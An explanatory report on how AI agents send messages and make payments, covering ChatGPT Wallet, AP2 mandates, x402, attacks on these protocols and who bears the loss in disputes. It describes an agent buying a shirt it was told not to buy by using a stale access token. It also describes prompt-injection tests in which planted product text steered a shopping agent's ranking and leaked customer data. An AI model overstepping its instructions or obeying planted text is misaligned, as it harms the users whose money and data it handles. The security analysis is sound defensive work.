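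| Agents contacted by each affected agent | Share that obey | *R* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 20 | 2 | 1,024 newly affected agents in the tenth round |
| 40 | 1 in 50 | 0.8 | Dies out after about 5 agents |
| 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 | Dies out after about 2 agents |

Developers can therefore stop an outbreak without making agents immune, as long as they bring *R* below 1. They can do this by training agents to obey fewer hidden instructions or by limiting how many new contacts an agent may message. Limiting contacts works even against an injection that nobody has seen before.

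The calculation optimistically assumes that each agent responds independently. If half the guesthouses use the same product, an instruction that fools one copy will probably fool most of them, and the attacker can test it in private first. The receiving agent has to treat a message's contents as untrusted even when it carries a valid signature from a known sender.

### Filters

Recipients can use software to filter messages before anyone reads them. If a filter blocks 95% of a spammer's messages, the spammer from the earlier example needs a response rate of one in 1,000 among people who would have seen the message without the filter. That deters the spammer more than a one-cent charge does. But the spammer can test drafts on a similar filter and send only those that pass.

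Checking whether AI wrote a message would not help curl, because every recent report involved AI to some extent. Filters work better when software can test the contents. Stenberg wrote in January that proposed code changes caused curl less trouble than security reports, because about 200 automatic checks run on each change before a person has to look at it. AI-written reports now often include a program that demonstrates the flaw, so software could test many of these reports too. Judging whether a bug is serious enough to count as a vulnerability would still be hard to automate, and Stenberg thinks AI models do it badly.

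A prompt injection can manipulate a filter that uses a language model, so the filter is safest if it can only label messages "show" or "hide". An attacker could then get one unwanted message through but couldn't make the filter send anything.

### Postage and deposits

A charge per message, like a charge per search, costs bulk senders far more than it costs Ruth. It discourages senders who expect very few responses, but has little effect when one success is worth a lot, such as a job offer or credit for finding a security flaw.

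People have repeatedly suggested that curl charge for reports. In January, Stenberg rejected the idea for the time being. Taking payments from many countries and handling disputes would create more work, and a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws. They might publish the flaws instead, or tell nobody.

With a deposit, honest senders get their money back. Suppose curl took a $10 deposit for each report and returned it if the report identified any real problem. Someone who was right one time in twenty would lose $9.50 per report on average. Anthropic would have lost only $40 on its scanner's batch of 45, because 41 of the findings were real. A deposit would have helped curl in 2025, when most of the reports were junk, but it would do little about the accurate reports that now take up the maintainers' time.

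A fee that the team keeps could at least pay for more maintainers. The July closure was a small test of whether anyone would pay. A support contract was the only way to have a report read, and no new customers signed up. Stenberg concluded that companies using curl weren't worried, but they may also have expected the team to handle any real emergency for free.

### Reputation

Recipients can also give priority to senders with a good record, though this puts newcomers at a disadvantage, as it does with signed web addresses. Jones (2026) reports that since 21 January 2026, first-time arXiv submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. Previously, an email address at a research institution was enough. The new rule means that a person vouches for each newcomer, but it makes submitting harder for researchers who don't know anyone suitable.

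A sender with a bad record can also lose access. 404 Media reports that arXiv bans authors for a year if their paper contains clear proof that they didn't check what an AI model wrote, such as invented references or a leftover remark from the model. The Next Web cites a study that found at least one invented reference in one in 277 papers in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. At that rate, about 150 of arXiv's 42,000 October papers would qualify for a ban. The ban gives authors a good reason to check their references, but it has no effect on the many papers without such obvious mistakes.

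Reputation systems fail when senders can easily replace an account that has a bad reputation or fake a good one. curl's maintainers found that HackerOne's reputation scores were not enough to keep junk out. On Moltbook, where agents earned "karma" from votes, one leading agent had 502,223 points and only 18 followers. Anyone could have registered thousands of extra accounts to vote for a favourite, though these figures don't prove that anyone did.

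### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is meant to make extra accounts hard to get without requiring people to give their names. It proves that its holder is a real person and that nobody else is using the same credential as a separate identity. One design works like this:

1. Ruth visits an issuer, perhaps a passport office, which checks that she is a real person and hasn't already received a credential.
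2. Her phone creates a secret number. The issuer signs it in scrambled form, so it never learns the number.
3. When Ruth joins a messaging service, her phone combines the secret with the service's name to compute a code that is always the same there but different everywhere else.
4. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the code comes from a properly signed secret without revealing which one.

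The service can now limit each code to ten messages a day, or block it for good. Ruth can't return under a new code, and not even the issuer can tell whose code it is. This protects her privacy better than a registry that holds her name, but a victim of fraud can't use the code to find the person responsible.

If Ruth lets her agents use the credential, they share her limit of ten messages a day, however many copies she runs. The credential shows that the messages are sent on a person's behalf, but not that anyone has read them. A similar limit of one account per person on Moltbook would have reduced 1.5 million accounts to about 17,000, but it would not have shown which posts came from agents and which came from people pretending to be agents.

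People can also rent out their credentials. Suppose a spammer pays $5 a month for each credential. At ten messages a day, a credential allows 300 messages a month, so the rent adds about 1.7 cents to the cost of each message. The spammer now needs one response in about 1,130 messages. The rent works like postage, except that it goes to the credentials' owners. Strict blocking raises the rent, because owners risk permanently losing access to the service. Those who most need the $5 are the most likely to accept that risk, and some people may hand over their credentials because an employer or relative forces them to.

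Some people could not get a credential. They may lack identity papers, live far from an issuer, have no suitable phone, or be afraid to register with their government. If 1% of a service's million users are in this position, requiring a credential shuts out 10,000 people. Adding more issuers would help, but unless the issuers compare their records, one person could collect a credential from each. Someone who replaces a lost phone could also end up with two credentials, because the issuer has to cancel the old secret without knowing what it was.

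Personhood credentials work best when a few people control many accounts, as on Moltbook. They would help much less with arXiv, where thousands of real researchers can each stay within a per-person limit, or with curl, where many people can now use AI tools to find real flaws.

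## How do agents pay?

Ruth's agent has to spend several hundred dollars on a flight and may also have to pay a cent or less for each search. Card payments suit a person making a large purchase, but they work less well when software fills in the checkout page and hardly work at all for a one-cent charge.

When Ruth buys a ticket herself, she types her card number into the airline's checkout page. The airline's payment processor passes the details to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which asks Ruth's bank to approve the charge. The bank replies within seconds, though the airline usually waits a day or more for the money.

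Meanwhile, fraud software at the airline, the processor and the bank estimates how likely the buyer is to be Ruth. It can check whether the device and location are familiar, how the buyer types and moves the mouse, how long they browsed before paying, and whether the order resembles earlier ones. A thief testing stolen card numbers tends to use an unfamiliar computer, go straight to the checkout and fill in the form at once. Ruth's agent, running in a data centre, may do the same, so software that stops thieves may also reject her order.

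### Approval of every purchase: ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI first tried to avoid the shop's checkout page. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving a ChatGPT conversation and charged the merchant a fee (Fortune, 2025). Walmart offered about 200,000 products this way from November. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that these users were roughly a third as likely to buy as those who clicked through to Walmart's own site. Some of that gap may be because people who click through are already keener to buy. Walmart nevertheless ended the pilot and put its own shopping assistant into ChatGPT, with customers paying through Walmart's system. By March 2026, OpenAI had turned to helping people find and compare products instead, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for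 Pro users* (2026).

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI released on 13 November 2026, leaves the checkout with the shop. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describe how a purchase works:

1. Ruth adds a card to the wallet once.
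2. Her "dot", OpenAI's name for a personal agent, prepares an order.
3. Ruth sees a review screen with the items, the total and the card.
4. She approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, which creates a record of what she allowed.
5. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
6. The agent pays the shop with the token, and the charge goes to Ruth's real card.

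The agent never has the real card number, so a prompt injection can't make the agent reveal it. The biometric check is also better evidence of Ruth's approval than a click, because an agent controlling her browser can click a button but can't supply her fingerprint.

Shops can accept the token through their existing checkouts, but their firewalls may block the agent and their fraud software may decline the order. In its guide for businesses, OpenAI asks shops to recognise Web Bot Auth signatures, and it is working with four fraud-prevention firms. Signatures could help fraud software identify a known operator's agent, but not the person using it. Jarboe (2026), in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part*, reports that tests by the company QAwerk found checkouts, product data and refund processes unready for agents.

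OpenAI has limited the launch of ChatGPT Wallet to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible US cards. The company wants to learn from a small group first, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Constantin reports that OpenAI isn't taking a share of purchases for now.

### Approval in advance: AP2 mandates

Suppose Ruth wants her agent to buy a return flight to Lisbon as soon as the fare falls below $450, and the fare drops at 3 a.m. With ChatGPT Wallet, the agent has to wait for her to wake up, and the fare may be gone by then. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets her sign the limits in advance.

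The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers what it may pay. Either kind can be "open", setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or "closed", approving one particular purchase.

| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Open, signed by Ruth | Return flight to Lisbon, 3–7 March | Up to $450, to either of two airlines |
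| Closed, signed by the agent | The exact flight it found | $431 to one of those airlines |
| Who checks it | The airline | The company that holds Ruth's card details, and the card network if involved |

Ruth's open payment mandate might look like this, with simplified names for the limits:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "cnf": "agent's public key: 7Qd1...",
  "exp": 1797033600,
  "constraints": {
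    "max_amount": "450.00 USD",
    "payees": ["air-one.example", "air-two.example"]
  }
}
```

The `vct` line gives the type and version of the mandate. The `cnf` line ties it to the agent's key, so nobody else can use a copy, and `exp` ends it on 12 December. When the agent finds a fare of $431, the purchase goes like this:

1. The airline creates a checkout with the flight and price, and signs it.
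2. The agent signs the two closed mandates. Each contains a hash of the airline's checkout, which ties it to that order.
3. The agent sends both payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds Ruth's card details. The provider's software checks that the closed mandate is within her limits and releases a payment credential.
4. The agent sends the credential and both checkout mandates to the airline. The airline's software checks that the flight is one Ruth allowed and that the hash matches its own checkout.
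5. The airline's payment processor confirms that the credential is for this order and takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts.

If a hidden instruction causes the agent to choose a $600 fare, the credential provider refuses to pay. If someone changes the order after the agent has signed, the hash no longer matches. Unlike the suitcase shop, the airline doesn't need to see Ruth's limit, because the credential provider checks it.

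AP2's designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker. They require ordinary code, not a language model, to carry out every check and run the screen where Ruth signs. But they rely on the agent itself to follow one important rule. After presenting an open mandate, it must not present another unless it has received a rejection. An agent that ignored this rule could try to buy two flights totalling $862 on a $450 mandate, so the credential provider would be wise to keep its own record of used mandates. The specification also doesn't cover an agent that passes its mandate to a subagent.

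A mandate for one task is much narrower than permission to use an account. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel describes an agent whose user tells it to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys the shirt anyway, using an access token that the user approved weeks earlier and that still allows purchases. The shop cannot see the new instruction. With AP2, the credential provider would refuse to pay because the user had not signed a mandate for the shirt. But if the shop has saved the user's card and accepts orders without a mandate, AP2 does not protect the user.

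AP2 also has a mode for users who are present. In that mode, Ruth sees the airline's final checkout and signs the closed mandates herself, much as she would approve a purchase in ChatGPT Wallet.

Visa and Mastercard have comparable schemes. In a summary of research it commissioned with the data company Artemis, Visa says its Trusted Agent Protocol and Visa Intelligent Commerce extend existing card authorization and fraud systems to purchases that an agent starts. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO standards body, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that Mastercard's Agent Pay already supports purchases in travel, retail and financial planning. He presents AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework as contributions to a shared way of proving that a person authorized an agent. He wants any such system to identify the agent,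 set limits on each transaction and let the person withdraw permission at any time.

### Why a one-cent payment doesn't work on a card

An agent can buy things too small for a person to bother with, such as a single weather forecast or a single search of a fare database. Suppose the seller charges one cent. A typical American payment processor charges an online seller about 2.9% of the price plus a fixed 30 cents, so the fee is

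*$0.30 + (0.029 × $0.01) ≈ $0.3003*

The seller earns one cent and owes 30. The fixed part of the fee matters much less as the price rises:

| Price | Card fee | Fee as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $0.30 | 3,003% |
| $1 | $0.33 | 33% |
| $10 | $0.59 | 5.9% |
| $431 | $12.80 | 3.0% |

A seller can reduce the fee by grouping purchases. If Ruth's agent buys $10 of credit and spends it on 1,000 searches, the seller pays 59 cents in fees instead of about $300. This works well when an agent buys repeatedly from the same seller. An agent buying one item from each of 1,000 sellers would have to open 1,000 accounts and put money in each. For these purchases, developers have looked for another payment rail (a system that moves money).

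### Machine-to-machine payment: x402

The web's designers reserved an error code, 402, for "Payment Required" in the 1990s, but websites rarely used it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, released x402, a payment system based on the code, in May 2025. Payments are usually in USDC, a stablecoin, or digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar. The tokens move on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and many x402 payments use one called Base.

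Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, give the example of an agent buying a weather forecast for 0.01 USDC. The agent first asks for the forecast as it would ask for any web page. The server answers with a price, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 402 Payment Required

{
  "resource": "/forecast?city=Lisbon",
  "amount": "0.01",
  "token": "USDC",
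  "network": "Base",
  "payTo": "0x4c1e...",
  "expires": 1796429100
}
```

The agent then:

1. Checks the price and signs an authorization to transfer one cent from its wallet to the seller's address.
2. Repeats its request with the signed authorization attached.

The seller's server passes the authorization to a facilitator, a company that checks the signature and the wallet's balance and then submits the transfer to the blockchain. Once the transfer goes through, the server sends the forecast. The exchange takes seconds, and the agent needs no account or API key with the seller.

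Blockchains charge a processing fee for each transfer, called gas, which x402 facilitators pay on behalf of their users. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimated the gas for 136.7 million payments on Base at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. That is less than a hundredth of the card's fixed fee, but a quarter of the price of a one-cent forecast. Payments much smaller than a cent therefore make sense only if sellers group them or the facilitator keeps paying the gas.

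x402 can also reveal more than a buyer expects. Each payment request includes the address of the item, a description and a reason for the payment. *Hardening x402* (2026) warns that these can contain names, email addresses or other personal details, and that both the seller's server and the facilitator can read them. If Ruth's agent gave "flight for medical appointment" as a reason, the facilitator would learn something it doesn't need to know.

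### How the designs compare

| | ChatGPT Wallet | AP2 with a card | x402 with USDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a payment | Existing card protections for eligible disputes | Card protections, with mandates as extra evidence | The transfer is final, though the seller can send a refund |
| Identity checks | The bank knows the cardholder, who passes a check for each purchase | The bank knows the cardholder, who signs the limits | None required by the protocol |
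| Speed | Waits for the user | Seconds, at any hour | Seconds, at any hour |
| Spending limits | The user approves each total | The mandate sets them | The wallet's balance, and any limits in the wallet's software |
| Who can freeze funds | The bank can block the card | The bank can block the card | USDC's issuer can freeze an address, and some wallet companies can block a customer |

AP2 also supports payment methods other than cards, such as stablecoins. If Ruth used a mandate to authorize a stablecoin payment, the signed limits would still apply, but she wouldn't have the card's protections.

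Ruth's bank watches her account for unusual charges and can block her card within minutes. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the tokens at a particular address, but it generally does this because of sanctions or a legal order. That won't help much when an agent pays the wrong seller, who can move the money long before anyone gets an order. The simplest protection with x402 is to keep only a few dollars in the agent's wallet.

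Facilitators have some control too. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that three of them handled 71% of x402 volume in May 2026. Any of them could refuse to process payments from a suspicious wallet, although its owner could try another facilitator.

### How much money agents really move

Most of the independent figures are for x402, because blockchains are public. These figures are hard to interpret. Anyone can pay themselves through a second wallet, and because facilitators pay the gas, doing it a million times costs them almost nothing. Someone might do this to test a system, collect rewards or make a project look popular. Researchers usually look for fake trading by searching for payments of identical amounts at regular intervals, but genuine agents also pay this way.

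In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling and colleagues instead checked whether the money ever reached anyone else. They collected every payment they could attribute to a known x402 facilitator on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, a total of $44.1 million. They then grouped wallets that had the same unusual source of funds or other signs of a link, and sorted the payments:

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
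|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a completely closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To someone outside any group they identified | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then stopped within two seconds of each other. Another 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had supplied it.

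The researchers put the value of genuine purchases between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments shown to have reached services in x402's main public catalogue from outside any linked group. The true value could be well above this, since many legitimate services may not appear in the catalogue. The upper figure counts every payment the researchers couldn't prove was circular. It is generous because it includes payments within linked groups, in case some of those groups are wallet companies handling real customers' purchases.

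The catalogue doesn't suggest a busy market either. Its 25,163 items for sale on Base shared only 811 payment addresses, and just 249 of those had ever received $10 or more.

Visa and Artemis used a different filter, removing trades and tests they judged artificial, and counted 109.6 million x402 transactions worth $15.0 million from May 2025 to 21 April 2026. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give about 14 cents. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a later total of $19 million, with roughly 4,000 wallets making about 90% of the spending. Both totals fall within the range that Ling and colleagues found, though they cover more blockchains and a different period.

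Less careful figures are much higher. *Hardening x402* repeats an estimate of $600 million a year as of early 2026. Ling and colleagues' totals for Base and Solana, another blockchain, come to about $69 million a year before artificial payments are removed. CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* gives three estimates of 30-day volume: $24 million from x402's own website, about $3 million from the data company Allium and under $2 million from Artemis.

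The market may have become smaller, with a larger share of genuine transactions. Four Pillars' *Where you at, x402?* reports that, by Artemis's count, artificial activity fell from around 90% of transactions in the early days to between 20% and 30%. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that volume, adjusted to exclude artificial payments, fell 77% from its peak in November 2025.

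Shopping with cards is probably far larger, but the figures are less informative. Jarboe reports a fifteenfold rise in AI shopping orders on Shopify, which provides software for online shops. A rise that large is easy to reach from a small base, and a customer who asks a chatbot for ideas but completes the checkout themselves has not delegated the payment.

### Attacks on x402

x402 has to coordinate a web server that replies in milliseconds with a blockchain that takes longer to settle a payment. Many of its security problems arise in that gap. Li and colleagues sent more than 25,000 payment requests through their own test systems and a public test blockchain, and checked some attacks on four live services.

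| Attack | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fails after delivery | The server sends the item before the transfer is final | Up to 5.2% of items unpaid with an honest facilitator, and 100% with a dishonest one |
| Submitting someone else's payment | An observer copies a signed authorization and submits it first, so the facilitator's attempt fails | The buyer pays but gets nothing |
| Reusing a payment | A buyer sends the same signed payment again and again | 248 deliveries for one payment on a live service |
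| Reading a stored copy | A cache, which saves pages to speed up the web, gives a paid page to people who haven't paid | Leaks in every test with the web server nginx, and on a live network |
| Manipulating the choice of seller | A dishonest seller writes a listing to attract agents, or creates several sellers | One crafted listing won 71.8% of agents' choices, and five fake sellers won 60.2% |

In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling and colleagues found another flaw in what the buyer signs. The signature covers the seller, the amount and the expiry time, but not the item. A buyer can ask for one item, sign the payment and then attach it to a request for a different item at the same price. The seller's software can prevent this by checking the item separately, but several official x402 software kits didn't do this properly. In tests on official kits and one live service, the worst of the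 flaws let buyers get every item they tried for without paying properly.

Most of these attacks harm sellers. Someone who gets 248 forecasts for the price of one has avoided paying $2.47, and the forecasts cost almost nothing to copy. Sellers lose more when they run a language model for every request. A buyer can ask a question that makes the model do a lot of hidden reasoning before giving a short answer. If the price depends only on the length of the answer, the seller pays for the reasoning.

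Sellers can fix much of this by recording each payment with the item it bought and refusing to accept the same payment twice. They can also wait until the transfer is final before delivering, but that delays the agent. A seller of one-cent forecasts might reasonably accept losing 5% of its revenue in exchange for faster replies, while a seller of $50 reports probably wouldn't.

### Attacks on AP2 and flaws in the written rules

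AP2's developers want merchants to trust that an agent's request reflects what the user wants. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether signed mandates achieve this. They built a shopping system based on an earlier version of AP2, with four agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. The user was present and had to approve the purchase.

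In ten ordinary trials, the system never put an irrelevant product first. When the researchers hid an instruction in one product's description telling the agent to rank that product first, the agent did so in all ten trials. In six, the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. The mandates were still valid, as the credentials were in the $98 suitcase order.

In another ten trials, the researchers posed as a user and asked for other customers' stored details. The system revealed them twice, but with so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. This failure is easier to prevent than the ranking attack. In the trials, an agent used a language model to decide who could see the details, whereas AP2's current version requires ordinary code to make such checks. Ordinary code can't do the ranking, because that requires judging which basketball shoes are best for Ruth.

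Newer models probably resist planted text better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user could also notice the wrong shoes before approving them. In AP2's autonomous mode, nobody would look at the order, so the mandate's limits would be the only protection against a poor choice.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines the written rules of four systems rather than attacking a working shop: x402, AP2, the Machine Payments Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, resembles x402 but supports several payment methods. The Agentic Commerce Protocol coordinates an agent's purchase through a merchant's existing payment system.

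The researchers translated each set of rules into a mathematical model and used a program called Tamarin to search for sequences of events that break a security requirement. One requirement is that a seller delivers an item only after someone has paid for it. The researchers assumed that an attacker can read, change and repeat messages, and that the agent may do things its user didn't intend. Tamarin can prove that a requirement always holds in the model or find an example in which it fails.

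Of the 86 cases, the team reproduced 46 that were already known or used to check the method, and the other 40 were new inconsistencies. Often each company's step was valid, but the whole transaction didn't match what the user had authorized. For each violation, the team added the missing rule and showed that the requirement then held. They confirmed ten representative findings with working code or other checks. The other new findings may be less serious in practice, because a careful company can add protections that the written rules leave out.

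### Should a person approve every purchase?

Asking Ruth about every payment removes much of the benefit of having an agent. She can't watch fares while she sleeps or approve 420 one-cent searches. CryptoSlate estimates that one confirmation takes 5 to 15 seconds, which costs 3 to 10 cents if the user's time is worth $25 an hour. That is trivial for a $431 flight but several times the price of a one-cent search. OpenAI seems to accept this argument for larger purchases too. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the company expects users to delegate more over time. Constantin adds that they would do so by setting limits on spending, categories or time periods, which is close to AP2's open mandates.

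Asking Ruth to approve every purchase lets her see the real order. A mandate can only contain limits that someone thought of beforehand. When she signs one for "a return flight to Lisbon under $450", she may not think to exclude a 14-hour overnight stop, but she would probably notice it on a review screen.

Consent fatigue weakens this case, although a charge of several hundred dollars may get more attention than a login prompt. If Ruth approves the charge without reading it, the shop can still use her fingerprint as proof that she agreed.

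Whether an approval is worth the interruption depends on the price (*L*), the chance that the order is wrong (*q*), the chance that Ruth notices (*d*) and the cost of her time (*t*). If a wrong order wastes the whole price, asking her is worthwhile when

*q × d × L > t*

Suppose one order in 200 is wrong and an approval costs her 10 cents of time. If she catches 90% of wrong orders, the agent should ask about anything over about $22. If she has become careless and catches only 10%, asking is worthwhile only above $200. Asking about small purchases can wear down her attention and make her approval of large ones less useful.

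This favours using a mandate for small purchases and having Ruth approve large ones herself. A dishonest seller could split a $300 charge into fifteen charges of $20 to stay below the approval threshold, so the mandate would also need a limit on total spending. The credential provider could enforce that limit if all the agent's payments went through it.

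## Who bears the loss when an agent acts wrongly?

A signed mandate records what Ruth allowed her agent to buy, but the agent can stay within every limit and still buy the wrong thing. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000 (*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, 2026). The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorized every payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the user did not get the holiday they asked for.

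Suppose the user, Ruth, pays $900 to move the trip to the right weekend, stays in a hotel worth $600 less to her than one by the beach, and pays $280 for her bags at the airport. She has lost $1,780, although nobody stole from her.

She can avoid some of this if she notices quickly. US rules require airlines to let customers either hold a fare for 24 hours without paying or cancel within 24 hours for free, if they book at least a week before departure. After that, she needs a legal reason to make somebody else pay.

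### Who could pay for the holiday

Wagman lists five parties that might bear the loss and writes that no rule decides among them. That is true of disputes about an agent's judgment, but the law is more settled than this suggests. Ruth's money has already left her account, so she bears the loss unless she can shift it to one of the other parties. She chose the agent, benefits from it, and could have checked the dates, which are all reasons to leave the loss with her. But she can't see how the agent reached its decision or fix the fault that caused it.

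The company that provides the agent can do both. But consumer software contracts often exclude losses like Ruth's or cap them at roughly what the customer has paid. If she pays $20 a month and the contract caps claims at a year's fees, she can recover at most $240.

The airline and the hotel have a good defence, because they supplied what the agent ordered. The airline's defence is weaker on the bags, because its own agent proposed the change. If that agent hid the change or described it misleadingly, Ruth may have a claim under consumer protection law.

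A booking platform may have ranked the hotel highly because the hotel paid for its position, or may have shown a listing that called the hotel "close to the beach". One company may also provide both the platform and the agent, in which case it both recommended the hotel and chose it.

The payment company carried out a valid instruction. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference, says that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Ruth's bank can see that she paid an airline, but not which weekend she wanted to travel.

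### Contracts made by software

An AI system is not a legal person under current US law, so Ruth's agent can't own property or owe damages, according to a law firm's analysis in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). A human travel agent who ignored her instructions might owe her compensation, but if her AI agent ignores them, she has to find a person or company with a legal duty to her.

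Her contract with the airline is probably still valid. Every US state except New York has adopted some version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, programs acting for two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, in the words of the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*). According to the drafters' commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that the Act applies only where both parties have agreed to deal electronically, but courts can infer agreement from behaviour such as shopping online.

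Congress passed a similar rule in 2000 as part of the E-SIGN Act. Under 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h), a contract made by an electronic agent is valid if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, an AI company, points out that the Act never defines what makes an action attributable. Section 9 of the state law, however, treats an electronic record as a person's own if it resulted from that person's act. The commentary includes acts performed through a software tool, such as a computer programmed to reorder stock when supplies run low.

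Ruth's agent has far more freedom than a stock system, but she asked it to book a holiday, so a court would probably attribute the booking to her. Attribution would be harder if the agent had bought a boat, or if an intruder had taken control of the agent.

Under Section 10 of the state law, if Ruth makes a mistake while dealing with the airline's software and the software gives her no chance to correct it, she can cancel the effect of the mistake. She has to tell the airline promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. But the commentary limits this right to mistakes made by people, so Ruth might have it if she typed a wrong date herself but not if her agent entered it.

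Another part of section 10 could matter more as mandates spread. If two parties agree on a security procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that party can cancel the result of an error the procedure would have caught. Suppose Ruth and the airline agree that the airline's software will compare every booking with the dates in her signed mandate, and the airline skips the check. She could argue that she is no longer bound by the booking. The drafters were thinking of orders that change in transmission, such as 100 items becoming 1,000, so a court might not extend the rule to an agent's misunderstanding.

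If neither provision applies, the ordinary law of mistake does. A buyer can sometimes undo a contract because of their own mistake if the seller had reason to know about it. An airline has no reason to suspect a mistake when an agent buys a family four seats for a July weekend, but it would have more reason if the agent ordered forty.

### Credit cards, debit cards and "unauthorized" payments

Two federal regulations cover most disputes about consumer card payments. Regulation Z covers credit cards, mainly in 12 CFR 1026.12 and 1026.13, and Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, in 12 CFR part 1005.

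| What went wrong | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card | Ruth owes at most $50 | Ruth owes up to $50 if she reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft, up to $500 if she is slower, and possibly more if she ignores a bank statement for 60 days |
| The hotel didn't provide the room as agreed | She can dispute the charge as a billing error | Regulation E gives her no equivalent right, though the card network's own rules may help |
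| The agent booked the wrong weekend | Probably an authorized purchase | Probably an authorized purchase |

The last row depends on what "unauthorized" means. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if the person who made it had no actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the card or login to, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary applies this exclusion even when the person goes beyond their instructions. If Ruth lends her debit card to her brother to buy groceries and he buys a television, she is liable for the television. The commentary on credit cards has a similar rule.

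Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* applies the same reasoning to agents, comparing an agent to someone the customer has handed a credit card. The comparison is inexact because Regulation E refers to a "person", meaning a human or an organisation, and an agent is neither. This probably wouldn't help Ruth, though, because a bank could reply that she gave access to the company that runs the agent, or that the agent was her tool and she made the payment herself. She would have a better argument if she had given the agent only a payment token with a $450 limit and somebody used it to charge $600, because she would not have given access to more than $450.

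Several banks have recently changed their terms to hold customers responsible for what their AI agents do. Citi's new terms treat everything a customer's outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a similar change at Wells Fargo in November.

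When an agent books the wrong weekend, these terms add little to the existing rule, but they may go beyond it when a thief steals Ruth's login from the agent's operator and empties her account. She never gave the thief access, so the transfers look unauthorized under Regulation E. The law behind the regulation invalidates contract terms that waive a customer's rights (15 U.S.C. § 1693l), and the official commentary doesn't let banks increase a customer's liability for carelessness. A bank that relied on its terms in such a case would risk losing the dispute. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks' liability terms for agents are unfair.

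Bank of America told CNBC in October that it would limit agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Kiplinger describes American Express, by contrast, as the only credit card provider that protects customers against an agent's incorrect purchases.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada and claims against AI providers

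The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI is Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

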